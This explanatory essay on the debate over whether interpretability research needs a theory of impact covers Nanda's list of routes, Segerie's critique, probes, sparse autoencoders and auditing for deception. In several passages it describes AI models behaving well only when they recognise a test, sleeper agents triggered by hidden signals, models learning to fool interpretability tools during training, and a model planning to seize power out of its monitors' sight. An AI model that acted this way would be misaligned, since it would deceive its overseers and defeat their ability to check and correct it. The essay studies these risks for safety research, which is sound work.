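# Should every interpretability project need a theory of impact?

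## Interpretability research and what a theory of impact is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can read a network's answers, but the answers alone do not show how it arrived at them or whether it would behave the same way in untested situations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, notes that lenders currently cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain those decisions. Many interpretability researchers also do this work because they expect AI systems to become much more capable and fear that such systems could do catastrophic harm in pursuit of goals their makers never intended. They hope that looking inside the systems would reveal the danger in time.

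Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a project's hoped-for impact they should have to spell out. Some want every project to begin with an account of how its results would make advanced AI safer. Others think such accounts are guesswork and that requiring them pushes people away from the research that matters most.

### Why networks are hard to read

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through a vast number of small automatic adjustments that make the model better at its task, such as predicting the next word. People write ordinary software partly for other people to read, with named variables and separate functions for separate jobs, but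 training adjusts the weights only to improve the model's predictions, whether or not a person could follow the result.

A model's size adds to the difficulty. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if it were a thousand times shorter than the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations, does not require a full explanation, but some researchers want one. The attempt to reverse-engineer a network nearly completely is called ambitious interpretability.

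A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. For the word "Paris", for example, a single layer might hold several thousand activations. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next, so researchers mostly study activations to learn how the model represents its input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Each neuron in the network produces a single activation. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature for "God" in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons. The feature was a combination of neurons rather than any single one, and you can picture it as a direction in a 512-dimensional space.

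Individual neurons generally don't stand for one thing, which makes networks much harder to interpret. A likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more at nearly right angles. The small overlaps between features do little damage because any given text involves only a few of them. But superposition makes it harder to tell what a neuron's activation means. The same neuron might respond to both Korean text and legal citations, and its activation alone would not show which is present. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) named superposition as the challenge his team was trying to resolve before it could build anything further.

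A circuit is a group of connected components that carry out a recognisable step of computation. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers traced the components that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Segerie points out that the analysis covers a single word and does not explain why those two names were the candidates.

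Researchers also have tools that don't require a circuit. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. Anthropic used simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a hidden signal. In a later review of his own essay, Segerie wrote that these results had surprised him, but he wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Probes also show only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

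Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses a representation. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction in the network's activations, or subtract it, to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, because it had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes this result in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and cautions that the vector might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. He doubts that this happened but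 thinks it should be checked.

Both a probe and a steering vector require the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second model, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few components that people can hopefully interpret. If **a** stands for the list of activations, the SAE looks for an approximation

**a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

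in which the directions **d** are the same for every input and the strengths f vary with it. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of activations, and training penalises both a poor approximation and the use of many strengths at once, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. With luck, each direction then matches one feature. SAEs have shown, for instance, that language models contain separate representations for people and things they know facts about and for those they do not. The approximation always leaves something out, however, and larger SAEs go on finding concepts in what smaller ones had left over.

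### From a finding to a safer world

A theory of impact is an explicit account of how a piece of research would lead to a goal, which here means lower risk from advanced AI. Many writers call this a "theory of change". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, gives one for each agenda. For work with probes and steering vectors, the theory is roughly that researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can rapidly develop tools for monitoring and control, and that these tools will help with real safety problems such as detecting hidden goals. This counts as a theory of impact, but it is thin. A sceptic would want to know who will run the tools, what they will do with the results, and whether a simpler method would have worked.

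People who write such accounts often choose their work by backchaining, which means reasoning backwards from a desired end state to what must be done now. Someone who wants developers to catch deceptive models before release might conclude that this requires a lie detector, that a lie detector requires a way to read what a model takes to be true, and that they should therefore study how to read this. Forward-chaining means choosing work that present methods and findings make possible, without a fixed end use. For example, a researcher who sees an SAE separate known from unknown names might next study what else it separates. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used both terms in a reply to Segerie's essay, where he complained that people in AI safety do too much backchaining and most other machine learning researchers do too much forward-chaining.

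A small case shows what a full account would have to contain. Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a language model recalls facts, for example how it completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". The project might lower the risk from advanced AI in this way:

1. The researcher finds the components that retrieve the fact, and confirms the finding by altering them and watching the answer change.
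2. The same mechanism turns out to serve facts of many kinds, and not just the locations of landmarks.
3. Knowledge of the mechanism allows someone to build a tool that compares what a model says with what it has recalled.
4. The tool still works on later and more capable models, and covers what a model knows about its own situation, such as whether it is under test.
5. Auditors, who examine a trained model for dangerous goals or behaviour before anyone uses it, run the tool and catch a model asserting what its own internals mark as false.
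6. The developer holds that model back or repairs it, and so keeps a dangerous system out of use.

The fifth step would matter most in a case of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well because it expects people to watch or change it, while having other goals. Such a model would pass ordinary tests.

Any of the six steps can fail even if all the earlier ones succeed. If each had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones had (an invented figure, and a generous one for some steps), the whole chain would have about a 12 per cent chance. The project can still be worth doing, because the harm it might prevent is very large and the same finding might help in other ways. But these odds are why some researchers distrust a justification that rests on a single chain.

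Writing the chain down also lets people question it. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), the write-up of a workshop session for AI researchers, suggests asking how much human understanding an application needs, how complete that understanding has to be, and whether the application needs a model's internals at all. In the fact-recall project, if the auditors only hope to catch some lies, a crude and partial tool will do, because catching even one lie is useful. If they want to certify that a model is hiding nothing, the tool must miss almost nothing, which makes the third and fourth steps far harder. The auditors could also work without internals, by questioning the model in several different ways and comparing its answers. That is the baseline, meaning the simplest existing method, and the project lowers the risk only to the extent that its tool catches what the baseline misses.

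Google DeepMind's researchers carried out a similar project, the SAE work on known and unknown names. It was relevant to a practical problem, the tendency of models to invent facts. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits the project mainly with providing evidence that SAEs are a good tool for discovering things nobody was looking for. A theory of impact based only on the problem of invented facts would have left out most of what the team valued about the project.

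### The course of the debate

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which Nanda published in 2022 while at Anthropic, collects 19 arguments he had heard for the work and became a common reference point for the discussion. In August 2023 Segerie published his essay against nearly all of them, and Ngo commented beneath it that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science. In December 2025 Nanda announced that his team at Google DeepMind had spent the past year moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, work aimed at specific safety problems and checked on measurable tasks, using whatever method works. One of his reasons was disappointment with the progress of the ambitious programme, including his own team's. Ngo objected again, this time to the habit of reasoning from theories of change. Leo Gao defended the older goal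 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and disputed claims that it was dead. Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging work on measured tasks favours whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding.

### Four different requirements

"Having a theory of impact" can refer to at least four different requirements, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Participants in this debate often treat them as a single requirement to support or oppose.

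Hardly anyone in the debate objects to asking that the field as a whole have some theory of impact. Even the entry on Nanda's list that reads "do we even need a theory of impact?" includes a short one, which is that it is hard to imagine a world where understanding AI systems would not help.

One could ask researchers to have some theories of impact in mind without requiring one for each project. They could then still pick their next experiment out of curiosity. The 2023 workshop took this approach. Participants said which routes to impact excited them, what success would look like and how those routes might fail, and the organiser was surprised by how much their motives varied. Looking back on his list, Nanda wrote that he wavers on how useful such thinking is from day to day, but that it is good to have several routes in mind.

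A much stricter rule would require researchers to state a theory of impact for each project before they start. A proposal without a convincing chain of steps would not go ahead. Segerie leans towards this rule when he asks DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expect their interpretability work to achieve, although he is addressing whole research programmes rather than single projects. Google DeepMind's team applies the rule to what it calls focused projects.

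The remaining requirement lets researchers begin without a theory, but after a period of exploration they must show how their findings connect to a goal that matters. The same team asks this of its exploratory projects, with a first check after about two weeks.

The positions differ mainly over these last two, the statement in advance and the link after exploration. If the researcher in the Eiffel Tower example must state her theory in advance, she writes out her six steps before the first experiment, and may never run it if a colleague finds the fourth step implausible. If the test comes later, she starts tracing components right away and has to show some weeks afterwards that her findings have a use, perhaps in predicting when the model will invent an answer. Without either rule, she continues for as long as she and her funder think she is learning how the model works.

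## The case for keeping a list of many possible routes to impact

A researcher who distrusts long chains of steps can still think about impact by keeping a list of ways her work might help and carrying on as long as several look plausible. The best-known such list is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which he wrote in one to three hours to clarify why his own research mattered. Several of the arguments came from a summary of Chris Olah's views, and Nanda warned that he had not thought hard about the categories and that some overlapped.

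### The routes on Nanda's list

The first route on the list is to help other alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Researchers who test only a model's behaviour can see that it gave a bad answer. If they could also see why, they would have a better idea of what to try next. A related route is to automate interpretability. If people can build trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability, those systems could do the slow work of interpreting more powerful ones.

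Interpretability might also help researchers predict future systems by revealing principles of how networks work and change with size. Nanda's example is induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They appear quite suddenly during training, and the model's ability to copy patterns jumps at the same time. Researchers who understood such jumps might foresee the next one, or at least notice it before anyone released the model.

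Auditing appears on the list in three versions. In the fullest, developers check a finished model for unintended goals and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. Nanda calls this a mulligan, a golf term for a second try at a bad shot. A narrower audit looks only for deception. Nanda considered this much easier, since auditors might manage it just by examining random parts of a model and identifying the features and circuits there, and he saw it as an option if interpretability turns out to be harder than he hopes. The third version takes place during training, so that developers who find a problem early can stop before they have spent much money and start again with a different method.

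Another route is to find evidence about threats. Researchers have predicted some failures of advanced AI from theory, and looking inside models could show whether these occur. A clear example of deceptive alignment might convince sceptics, draw more people to the problem and make it easier for developers to agree to slow down.

Several routes would use interpretability to train models. Ordinary training rewards a good answer however the model reached it, but people who could see the model's reasoning could reward it for being right for the right reasons. If each AI system helps supervise the training of the next, developers could check every system in the series. They could also build an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, so that signs of deception count against the model. In the ambitious version, training cannot produce a model that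 fools the tool. In the modest version it can, but fooling the tool is hard enough that training tends to produce an honest model instead. Developers could also intervene part-way through training, before the model is capable enough to hide anything. A more technical proposal aims to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it actually knows. Training would favour models whose behaviour has a short explanation, because an honest report might take less explaining than an imitation of what a person would say.

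Companies and governments could use the tools to inspect one another's models, which would give rival developers less reason to distrust each other. If interpretability became easy, people might expect every company to inspect a model before releasing it, and regulators could set stricter rules because they could check compliance. Nanda also lists two changes in the culture of machine learning. Researchers who are used to understanding their models would know more about how they fail, and they would notice sooner when they do not understand one. In an analogy Nanda borrows from Olah, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not worry about a bigger bridge, but someone who has seen a proper structural analysis would notice if it were missing.

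Finally, people might learn from a model without deploying it, an idea known as microscope AI. They would train a system to do a complex task, work out how the system does it, and then do the task themselves. One reader was surprised that Nanda had left out the scientific benefits of extracting what models have discovered about the world. Nanda replied that he would count this as microscope AI.

Nanda announced 19 routes, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique reproduces a numbered list of 20. The last is the proposal on eliciting latent knowledge, which Nanda credits to another researcher, Tao Lin. Nanda may have added it after writing his introduction, since his published ratings also cover only 19 routes.

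### How a small group rated them

Nanda recommends quickly rating each route on the list out of ten. He did this with a small discussion group and published the resulting order. The order below uses Segerie's numbering to match the results to the routes.

| Kind of route | Place in the group's ratings |
|---|---|
| Helping other alignment research | 1st |
| Auditing | for deception 2nd; a finished model 3rd; a training run 10th |
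| Evidence about threats | 4th |
| Use in training | checking each system in a series 5th; intervening during training 6th; better human feedback 8th; tools in the loss function 13th |
| Predicting future systems | general principles 7th; sudden jumps 11th |
| Training AI systems to interpret others | 9th |
| Coordination and regulation | expectations of companies 12th; regulation 18th; trust between developers 19th |
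| Cultural change | knowing how models fail 14th; noticing what is missing 16th |
| "Do we even need a theory of impact?" | 15th |
| Microscope AI | 17th |

Of the highly rated routes, auditing a finished model was the most controversial. The group rated the entry that questions the need for any theory of impact above microscope AI and regulation. Nanda warned that the ratings were very off-the-cuff and that nobody should take them seriously or expect the participants to stand by them. They are weak evidence about which routes are best, and other people disagreed with them. One reader who later filled in the same form was much keener on trust and cooperation, which the group had rated last. But the exercise revealed a disagreement that the participants could then argue about.

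### Auditing a finished model or using the tools in training

Nanda was much more enthusiastic than the others about auditing a finished model, and more sceptical about using interpretability tools in training. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score, so if part of the score comes from an interpretability tool, the model may learn to fool the tool instead of becoming honest. A model trained without such a tool gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to one. In Nanda's analogy, sophisticated aliens are reading his mind, and he has no idea how to think a deceptive thought that their tools would miss. One commenter thought he had the analogy backwards, and that a very capable model would be more like an adult whose mind is being read by a group of five-year-olds and who has a pretty good idea of how to avoid them.

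The others thought that a deceptive model might not need to think deceptive thoughts while people were scanning it. If it knew the scan was coming, it could prepare habits in advance and later follow them without thinking. They also argued that training has to produce an unsophisticated deceiver before it can produce a sophisticated one. A tool that catches the unsophisticated one could steer training away from deception before the model became good enough to beat the tool.

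Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also preferred using the tools in training, but for a different reason. He did not see how an audit would change the outcome. If the auditors find that a model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If they find that it is dangerous, its developer will not release it, but another company using the same approach may cause the disaster by accident because it lacks the tools or does not bother to use them. An audit could still gain time by convincing everyone of the danger. Shah wrote that this would matter only if people had been uncertain about the risk beforehand, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra time made the difference. Using the tools in training requires only that models trained without them would turn out deceptive, which the story about auditing also assumes, and that the tools remove the deception.

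Some invented probabilities illustrate the argument. Suppose people are uncertain about the risk, and a model trained without the tools has a 0.5 chance of being deceptive. If it is deceptive, an audit has a 0.4 chance of producing convincing evidence, and if it does, the extra time has a 0.3 chance of making the difference. If developers instead use the tools in training, there is a 0.2 chance that this removes the deception.

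Auditing: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Use in training: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Training scores higher, even though removing the deception is less likely than either of the later steps in the audit. But someone who shares Nanda's worry that training would break the tool might lower the 0.2 to 0.1, which would reduce training's score to 0.05, below auditing's. Shah himself noted that the probability of each step matters as well as the number of steps. He added that developers could do both, with one method in the training process and a mechanistic audit at the end.

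A year later, in March 2023, he added a note saying he had undersold auditing. If people know that a company audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something risky, and may be less inclined to race against it. He had no strong opinion on whether this would happen in practice. The argument avoids his original objection, because an audit can reassure rivals even when it finds nothing wrong. It also relies on trust between developers, the route that Nanda's group rated lowest.

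Two other objections concern what a company would do with a bad result. Charlie Steiner, in a comment that Segerie quotes, points out that a company whose model fails an audit can't simply train another and hope for better luck. Unless it understands what went wrong, the next model will probably have the same fault. This is a problem for Nanda's comparison with a mulligan, although a company with a long lead over its rivals might have time to find the cause. Another commenter doubted that companies would hold back a flawed but useful model. He pointed out that OpenAI was gradually releasing its image generator, DALL-E, despite knowing that it depicted nurses as women and chief executives as men. Both objections favour work that helps developers build a safe model in the first place, but DALL-E's fault is much milder than that of a model that might kill people.

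### Later lists and the workshop exercise

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, published *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* on 13 April 2022, about a month after *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* appeared. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field that Nanda co-authored with many others, organises possible applications by goal, such as monitoring models, controlling them and predicting their behaviour.

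*Impact stories for model internals*, written by the organiser of the 2023 workshop session, describes the list of 11 "impact stories" used there. He had found that some items on existing lists mixed several ideas, and that others did not require anyone to understand the model. One of his additions, mechanistic anomaly detection, shows how a method can be useful without that understanding. Suppose a model usually picks answers based on whether they are true, but once picks one based on whether the user would like it. Without identifying the reason, a detector could flag that the model had arrived at this answer in an unusual way, and people could look into it before acting on the answer.

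The workshop's organiser had expected people in AI safety to care mostly about auditing, eliciting latent knowledge and overseeing systems whose work is hard for people to judge. Three of them gave him feedback beforehand. One favoured scientific understanding, another editing models and the third auditing. The workshop participants were most excited about auditing, removing knowledge from models, anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. They had chosen to attend a session on model internals, so their preferences are weak evidence about the wider field. Still, the variety of their motives surprised the organiser, and a proposal that gave only one official reason for the work would hide that variety.

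His list also allows for routes that might backfire. If researchers could explain a three-year-old model well but not the one a company was about to release, the contrast might show people how little anyone understood the new model. But progress in interpretability might equally give people a false sense of security. Nanda's list contains only benefits, and Segerie argues that a theory of impact should also explain why the benefits outweigh the possible harms.

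### What a long list can justify

In his later review of the longlist, Nanda stood by its main point, that interpretability can help in many ways, although he thought some routes were much more important than others. He advised keeping several in mind instead of backchaining from "a specific and fragile theory of change". A researcher who does this doesn't have to abandon her work whenever someone finds a weak step in one of her arguments for it.

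A list of many routes gives more protection if the routes would fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of 19 routes has a 5 per cent chance of working (an invented figure). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 per cent. But suppose they all depend on, say, tools that still give correct readings on far more capable models, and there is a 20 per cent chance of getting such tools. With the tools, each route has an independent 25 per cent chance of working, so its overall chance is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least one works is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁹), or just under 20 per cent, and adding more routes that depend on the same tools could never raise it above 20 per cent.

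Many of Nanda's routes do share this requirement. A company can't audit an advanced model, train it against a deception detector or prove to a regulator that it is safe if the tools misread it. The top-rated route, helping other alignment research, may also depend on the rest. Segerie accepts that interpretability could help in this way, but thinks it would do so only if the other routes work. Some routes need much less from the tools. A single well-documented case of deception could persuade sceptics even if the tools missed most cases. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda described a sliding scale of success. He would call it reasonably useful if a large team could spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment. A tool that gave a reasonable idea within a day of whether a system was deceptive would be more useful, and one that other alignment researchers could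 run automatically to check their own methods would be better still. Because partial success has some value, the list is less likely to fail entirely than if every route required a complete understanding.

The list is much less useful for choosing between projects. Almost anyone who learns something about a network could say, like the researcher in the Eiffel Tower example, that their work will help auditors, improve human feedback, reveal general principles and make the field more curious about its models. A researcher whose project fits none of these could still cite the entry on whether a theory of impact is necessary. Nanda's list does not estimate the resources each route requires or compare it with methods that don't involve a model's internals, so a reader cannot use it to reject anything. Segerie adds that it is very difficult to pursue many objectives at once, and that people would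 do better to work on each one directly. For instance, someone who mainly wants companies to cooperate could work on AI governance.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) proposes a stricter standard, which judges interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. By that standard, the fact-recall researcher could not just mention auditing. She would have to name a decision that an auditor could make only with her results. She might manage this for one or two routes, and would probably have to drop her claim about making the field more curious. A funder would learn more from a short list of routes that have passed this test, and that depend on different things, than from all 19.

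Nanda later became disappointed with ambitious interpretability. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. The routes on Nanda's list that need such an understanding, above all the full audit, are now much weaker. The routes that need only a partial explanation remain, so a researcher who had kept the whole list would still have reasons to work on interpretability, though she would need some other way to decide which of her projects to give up.

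## The case that nearly every proposed route fails

In an August 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list entry by entry and rejected almost all of it. He taught courses on AI safety and had steered many students towards interpretability, but he had had no ready answer when someone asked after one of his talks what the point of it was. For each route, he asks how interpretability would produce the promised benefit and whether some other method would produce it sooner.

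### Doing without interpretability

Segerie thinks that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. A developer who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud can ask it in a few hundred different ways and read the answers. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he would expect the discovery to have relied heavily on ordinary prompting. Reviewing the essay later, he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. But he put his confidence in the general claim at only 30 to 70 per cent.

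Segerie's complaint that one project cannot serve many aims depends on how much the aims differ in the work they require. Suppose an interpretability project achieves 30 per cent (an invented figure) of what a more direct project would achieve on each of four aims. If it serves all four at once, it achieves 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times as much as a direct project with one aim. But a tool for auditors has to be reliable, while a demonstration for politicians has to be easy to follow, and a researcher who works on one may have no time for the other. If she serves only one aim, she achieves 30 per cent of what the direct project would have, and should have chosen that instead. Segerie later gave this objection less weight and accepted that interpretability could help a little with several goals at once.

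He also recommends working back from the ways AI might cause a catastrophe to the work that would prevent each one. When he tried this with a list of risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, he judged that at least half did not directly involve deception or interpretability. Atomic bombs are still dangerous even though people understand exactly how they work. He concluded that coordination between companies and governments matters more, and that technical researchers should build tests for dangerous capabilities, demonstrate alarming behaviour and help regulators write workable rules. Ngo objected to this way of choosing research, but even someone who accepts it has to look at the risks that interpretability might reduce, mainly deception.

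### Predicting future systems

Nanda had hoped that studying induction heads, the components that help a model continue a pattern, would show how researchers might foresee sudden jumps in ability. Segerie replies that nobody needed interpretability to discover the jump in this case. Researchers had the model copy random sequences of text at different points in training and saw it go from failing to succeeding. Looking inside the model showed them only that the heads appeared at the same time.

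He argues that researchers also noticed grokking before they explained it. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, long after it seemed to have stopped learning. He also cites DALL-E 2, an image generator that could not spell words in its pictures, though a rival system, Imagen, could do so two months later. Reading new papers would have been a better way to find out whether the fault would last than studying DALL-E 2's internals.

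An explanation that comes late can still help with the next forecast. If researchers know which components a model needs before it can copy, they can watch for them in a new model. But when Segerie reviewed his essay, he knew of no reliable prediction of this kind, and he was more than 90 per cent confident that this part of his critique had held up.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read Segerie's essay to give it a chance to dissuade him, but it mostly didn't. He commented that much of the essay says existing work is unimpressive, which does not refute the routes: "We can just do better work." His reply works well against the argument about prediction, because Segerie shows only that researchers have not made such forecasts, which leaves open whether they can. Still, a long record of failure is a reason to expect less of the next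 attempt, and a funder needs some reason to think the new work will be better.

Later work addressed one of Segerie's objections. He had dismissed microscope AI, the idea of learning from a model without deploying it, partly because a study of the chess program AlphaZero had looked only for concepts that people already knew. Schut and colleagues then found new concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. Segerie calls this "very cool" in his review, but he expects future general-purpose systems to teach such concepts directly, without anyone needing to look inside them.

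### Auditing for deception

A month after the essay appeared, Mateusz brought Segerie together with Lucius, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, and suggested that Segerie begin with his strongest argument. Segerie chose the claim that auditing for deception is out of reach.

Segerie does not see how auditors might detect deception by examining random parts of a model, as Nanda had suggested. Researchers who understand the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John" have learned nothing about whether the model is deceiving them. He also cites alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of combating deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached the second level and had already had negative results at the fourth.

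Better tools might not be enough, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when the auditors look. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, yet still take the chance when it comes. It might behave well only because it has concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good general strategy.

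Methods that work on visible faults are also hard to apply to deception. In a 2018 project, researchers studied a network that generated pictures of churches, often with trees beside them. They removed the trees by marking them in the pictures, finding the units most responsible for those parts and switching those units off. Segerie points out that nobody can mark deception this way, because a deceptive model's answers look like an honest model's.

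Researchers can get around this by making a model deceptive on purpose, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents. They then know which answers are deceptive and can train a probe to distinguish them from the others. Segerie had recommended building deliberately deceptive models. In his review he conceded that "out of reach" was a little too strong, but he still thought auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability, since the first major audits relied on prompts and behaviour. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed how such audits can fail, because the misbehaviour appeared only after Anthropic's researchers had altered the model's activations. If Nanda's worry about that experiment proves unfounded, auditors needed access to the model's internals to find the misbehaviour.

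*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, addresses a more general fear, that a model could hide its deception from any tool. It accepts that this is possible in principle, because cryptography shows that even a fairly small program could conceal its behaviour from any search people could carry out. But training produces only programs that a network can learn, and these may be much easier to inspect. Similarly, no method can prove how every possible program will behave, but computer scientists can still prove important facts about many of the programs people actually write.

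Segerie shares Nanda's worry that models trained against interpretability tools may learn to fool them, and he warns that knowledge of a model's internals could help developers make AI more capable. Rohin Shah replied that both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. For instance, a company that rewards a model for answers that people judge honest may teach it only to seem honest. Shah's reply removes a reason to move researchers from interpretability to other alignment techniques, but not a reason to move them into governance. Shah added that if Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development, he should have argued against almost every theory of impact for alignment. Segerie does say in his essay that a version of his argument applies to alignment in general.

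### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing all the features in a model and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie considers this "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is not dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is planning violence, or only that it can recognise a gun, as a filter for violent images must. He compares this to judging whether a substance is dangerous from a list of its atoms, which nobody can do.

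The properties that worry people are abilities of the whole model, such as hacking, flattery or awareness of its own situation. This awareness probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. Removing all of these features would make the model much less useful, so a developer would be unlikely to do it.

The search is also very large. Because of superposition, auditors cannot check neurons one at a time. Even checking every possible set of neurons in a layer of 512 would mean examining 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, sets, and features can be any direction in the activation space. SAEs avoid this search by learning a limited number of useful directions, and Segerie admits he was surprised by how well they worked. But the SAEs he discusses recovered only about 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a model using those reconstructions would perform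 very poorly. An SAE trained on a sleeper agent's ordinary behaviour might also contain no feature for the deception, because nothing in the training text triggered it.

Even a perfect SAE would not answer the first objection. Auditors who found a feature for lying would not know whether the model understands lies, can lie or is lying to them without also knowing how the model uses the feature. Olah aims to find this out by studying circuits as well as features. Segerie is too quick to regard this as the same plan in different terms, since a chemist who knows how the atoms in a substance are joined can say much more about it than one who has only a list of them. But researchers would then need something close to a full account of the model, and they are a long way from one.

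Few of Segerie's critics defend the full list. Demski agreed that the version Segerie attacked was a bad idea, and *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* considers it neither likely nor desirable that we will understand networks completely, down to the neurons. It suggests that auditors could work at a larger scale, as engineers do when they calculate whether a bridge will stand from the loads on its beams and ignore the vibrations of individual crystals in the steel. Neural networks may also have separate levels, with simple operations such as copying a name at one and more complex behaviours at another. If deception belongs to the higher level, and only a few behaviours at that level are active for each word, a tool could check all of them with little computation.

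Nobody has shown that networks are built this way. The reply offers the idea as a "plausible myth", a story with a reasonable chance of being true, and gives none of its stories more than a 50 per cent chance. That is enough to answer someone who claims that interpretability cannot work, but, as the reply says, it does not show that interpretability is a better use of a researcher's time than the alternatives.

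### "Not the most direct way"

For many of the remaining routes, Segerie repeats a single objection, that interpretability is "not the most direct way" to the goal. These are the methods he would use instead:

| Goal on Nanda's list | What Segerie would do instead |
|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Test how it behaves |
| Trust between developers | Work on AI governance and win over experts |
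| Evidence to support a slowdown | Show in other ways that a model is deceptive |
| Better human feedback | Train models on the steps of their reasoning, or use other forms of oversight |
| Higher expectations of companies, and regulation | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| Cultural change in machine learning | Give interviews and write standards and benchmarks |

In support of testing, he cites a paper with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, none of which mentions interpretability. He adds that interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks, the prompts that get GPT models to ignore their restrictions. Amodei, by contrast, hopes that looking inside models might one day let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Both could be right, since people can find individual jailbreaks by trial and error without knowing how to rule out the rest.

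An indirect route can still reach the goal, so this objection only shows that interpretability is a poor choice where the direct method works. It seems a poor choice for building trust between developers, which depends on much more than a technical tool. The case against using it for auditing is less clear, because a capable model may detect testing.

Segerie left a few routes open. He called finding a model's goal and replacing it with a better one "a promising quest", because researchers would not have to understand the rest of the model. Demski said his plans were closest to this route, which the essay had barely criticised. Segerie's favourite argument for interpretability was outreach, since the subject attracts students and gives people a simple way into AI safety. He also conceded that "there probably should be a non-zero amount of researchers working on interpretability".

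Segerie still wanted DeepMind and OpenAI to write down what they expected to achieve. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but spoke only for himself, offered some examples in his reply. In one, two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, and a tool detects which topics are represented inside each one. The debaters could then criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Segerie would have asked how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination, and Shah admitted that he did not know.

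### Models that reason in readable text

Segerie would prefer a world in which nobody has to examine a model's internals. Language models solve hard problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people or other programs can read. He doubted that a model could plan to seize power in a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next word or part of a word. If it couldn't, it would have to write down some of the plan, where a monitor could catch it.

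The safety researcher Fabien Roger had set out this idea as a group of hypotheses and gave them a 20 per cent chance of being true. Segerie's estimate was about 60 per cent, which still leaves about a 40 per cent chance that they are false. He wanted developers and regulators to help make them true, and in his review he warned against new designs that let a model do more of its reasoning in activations instead of text.

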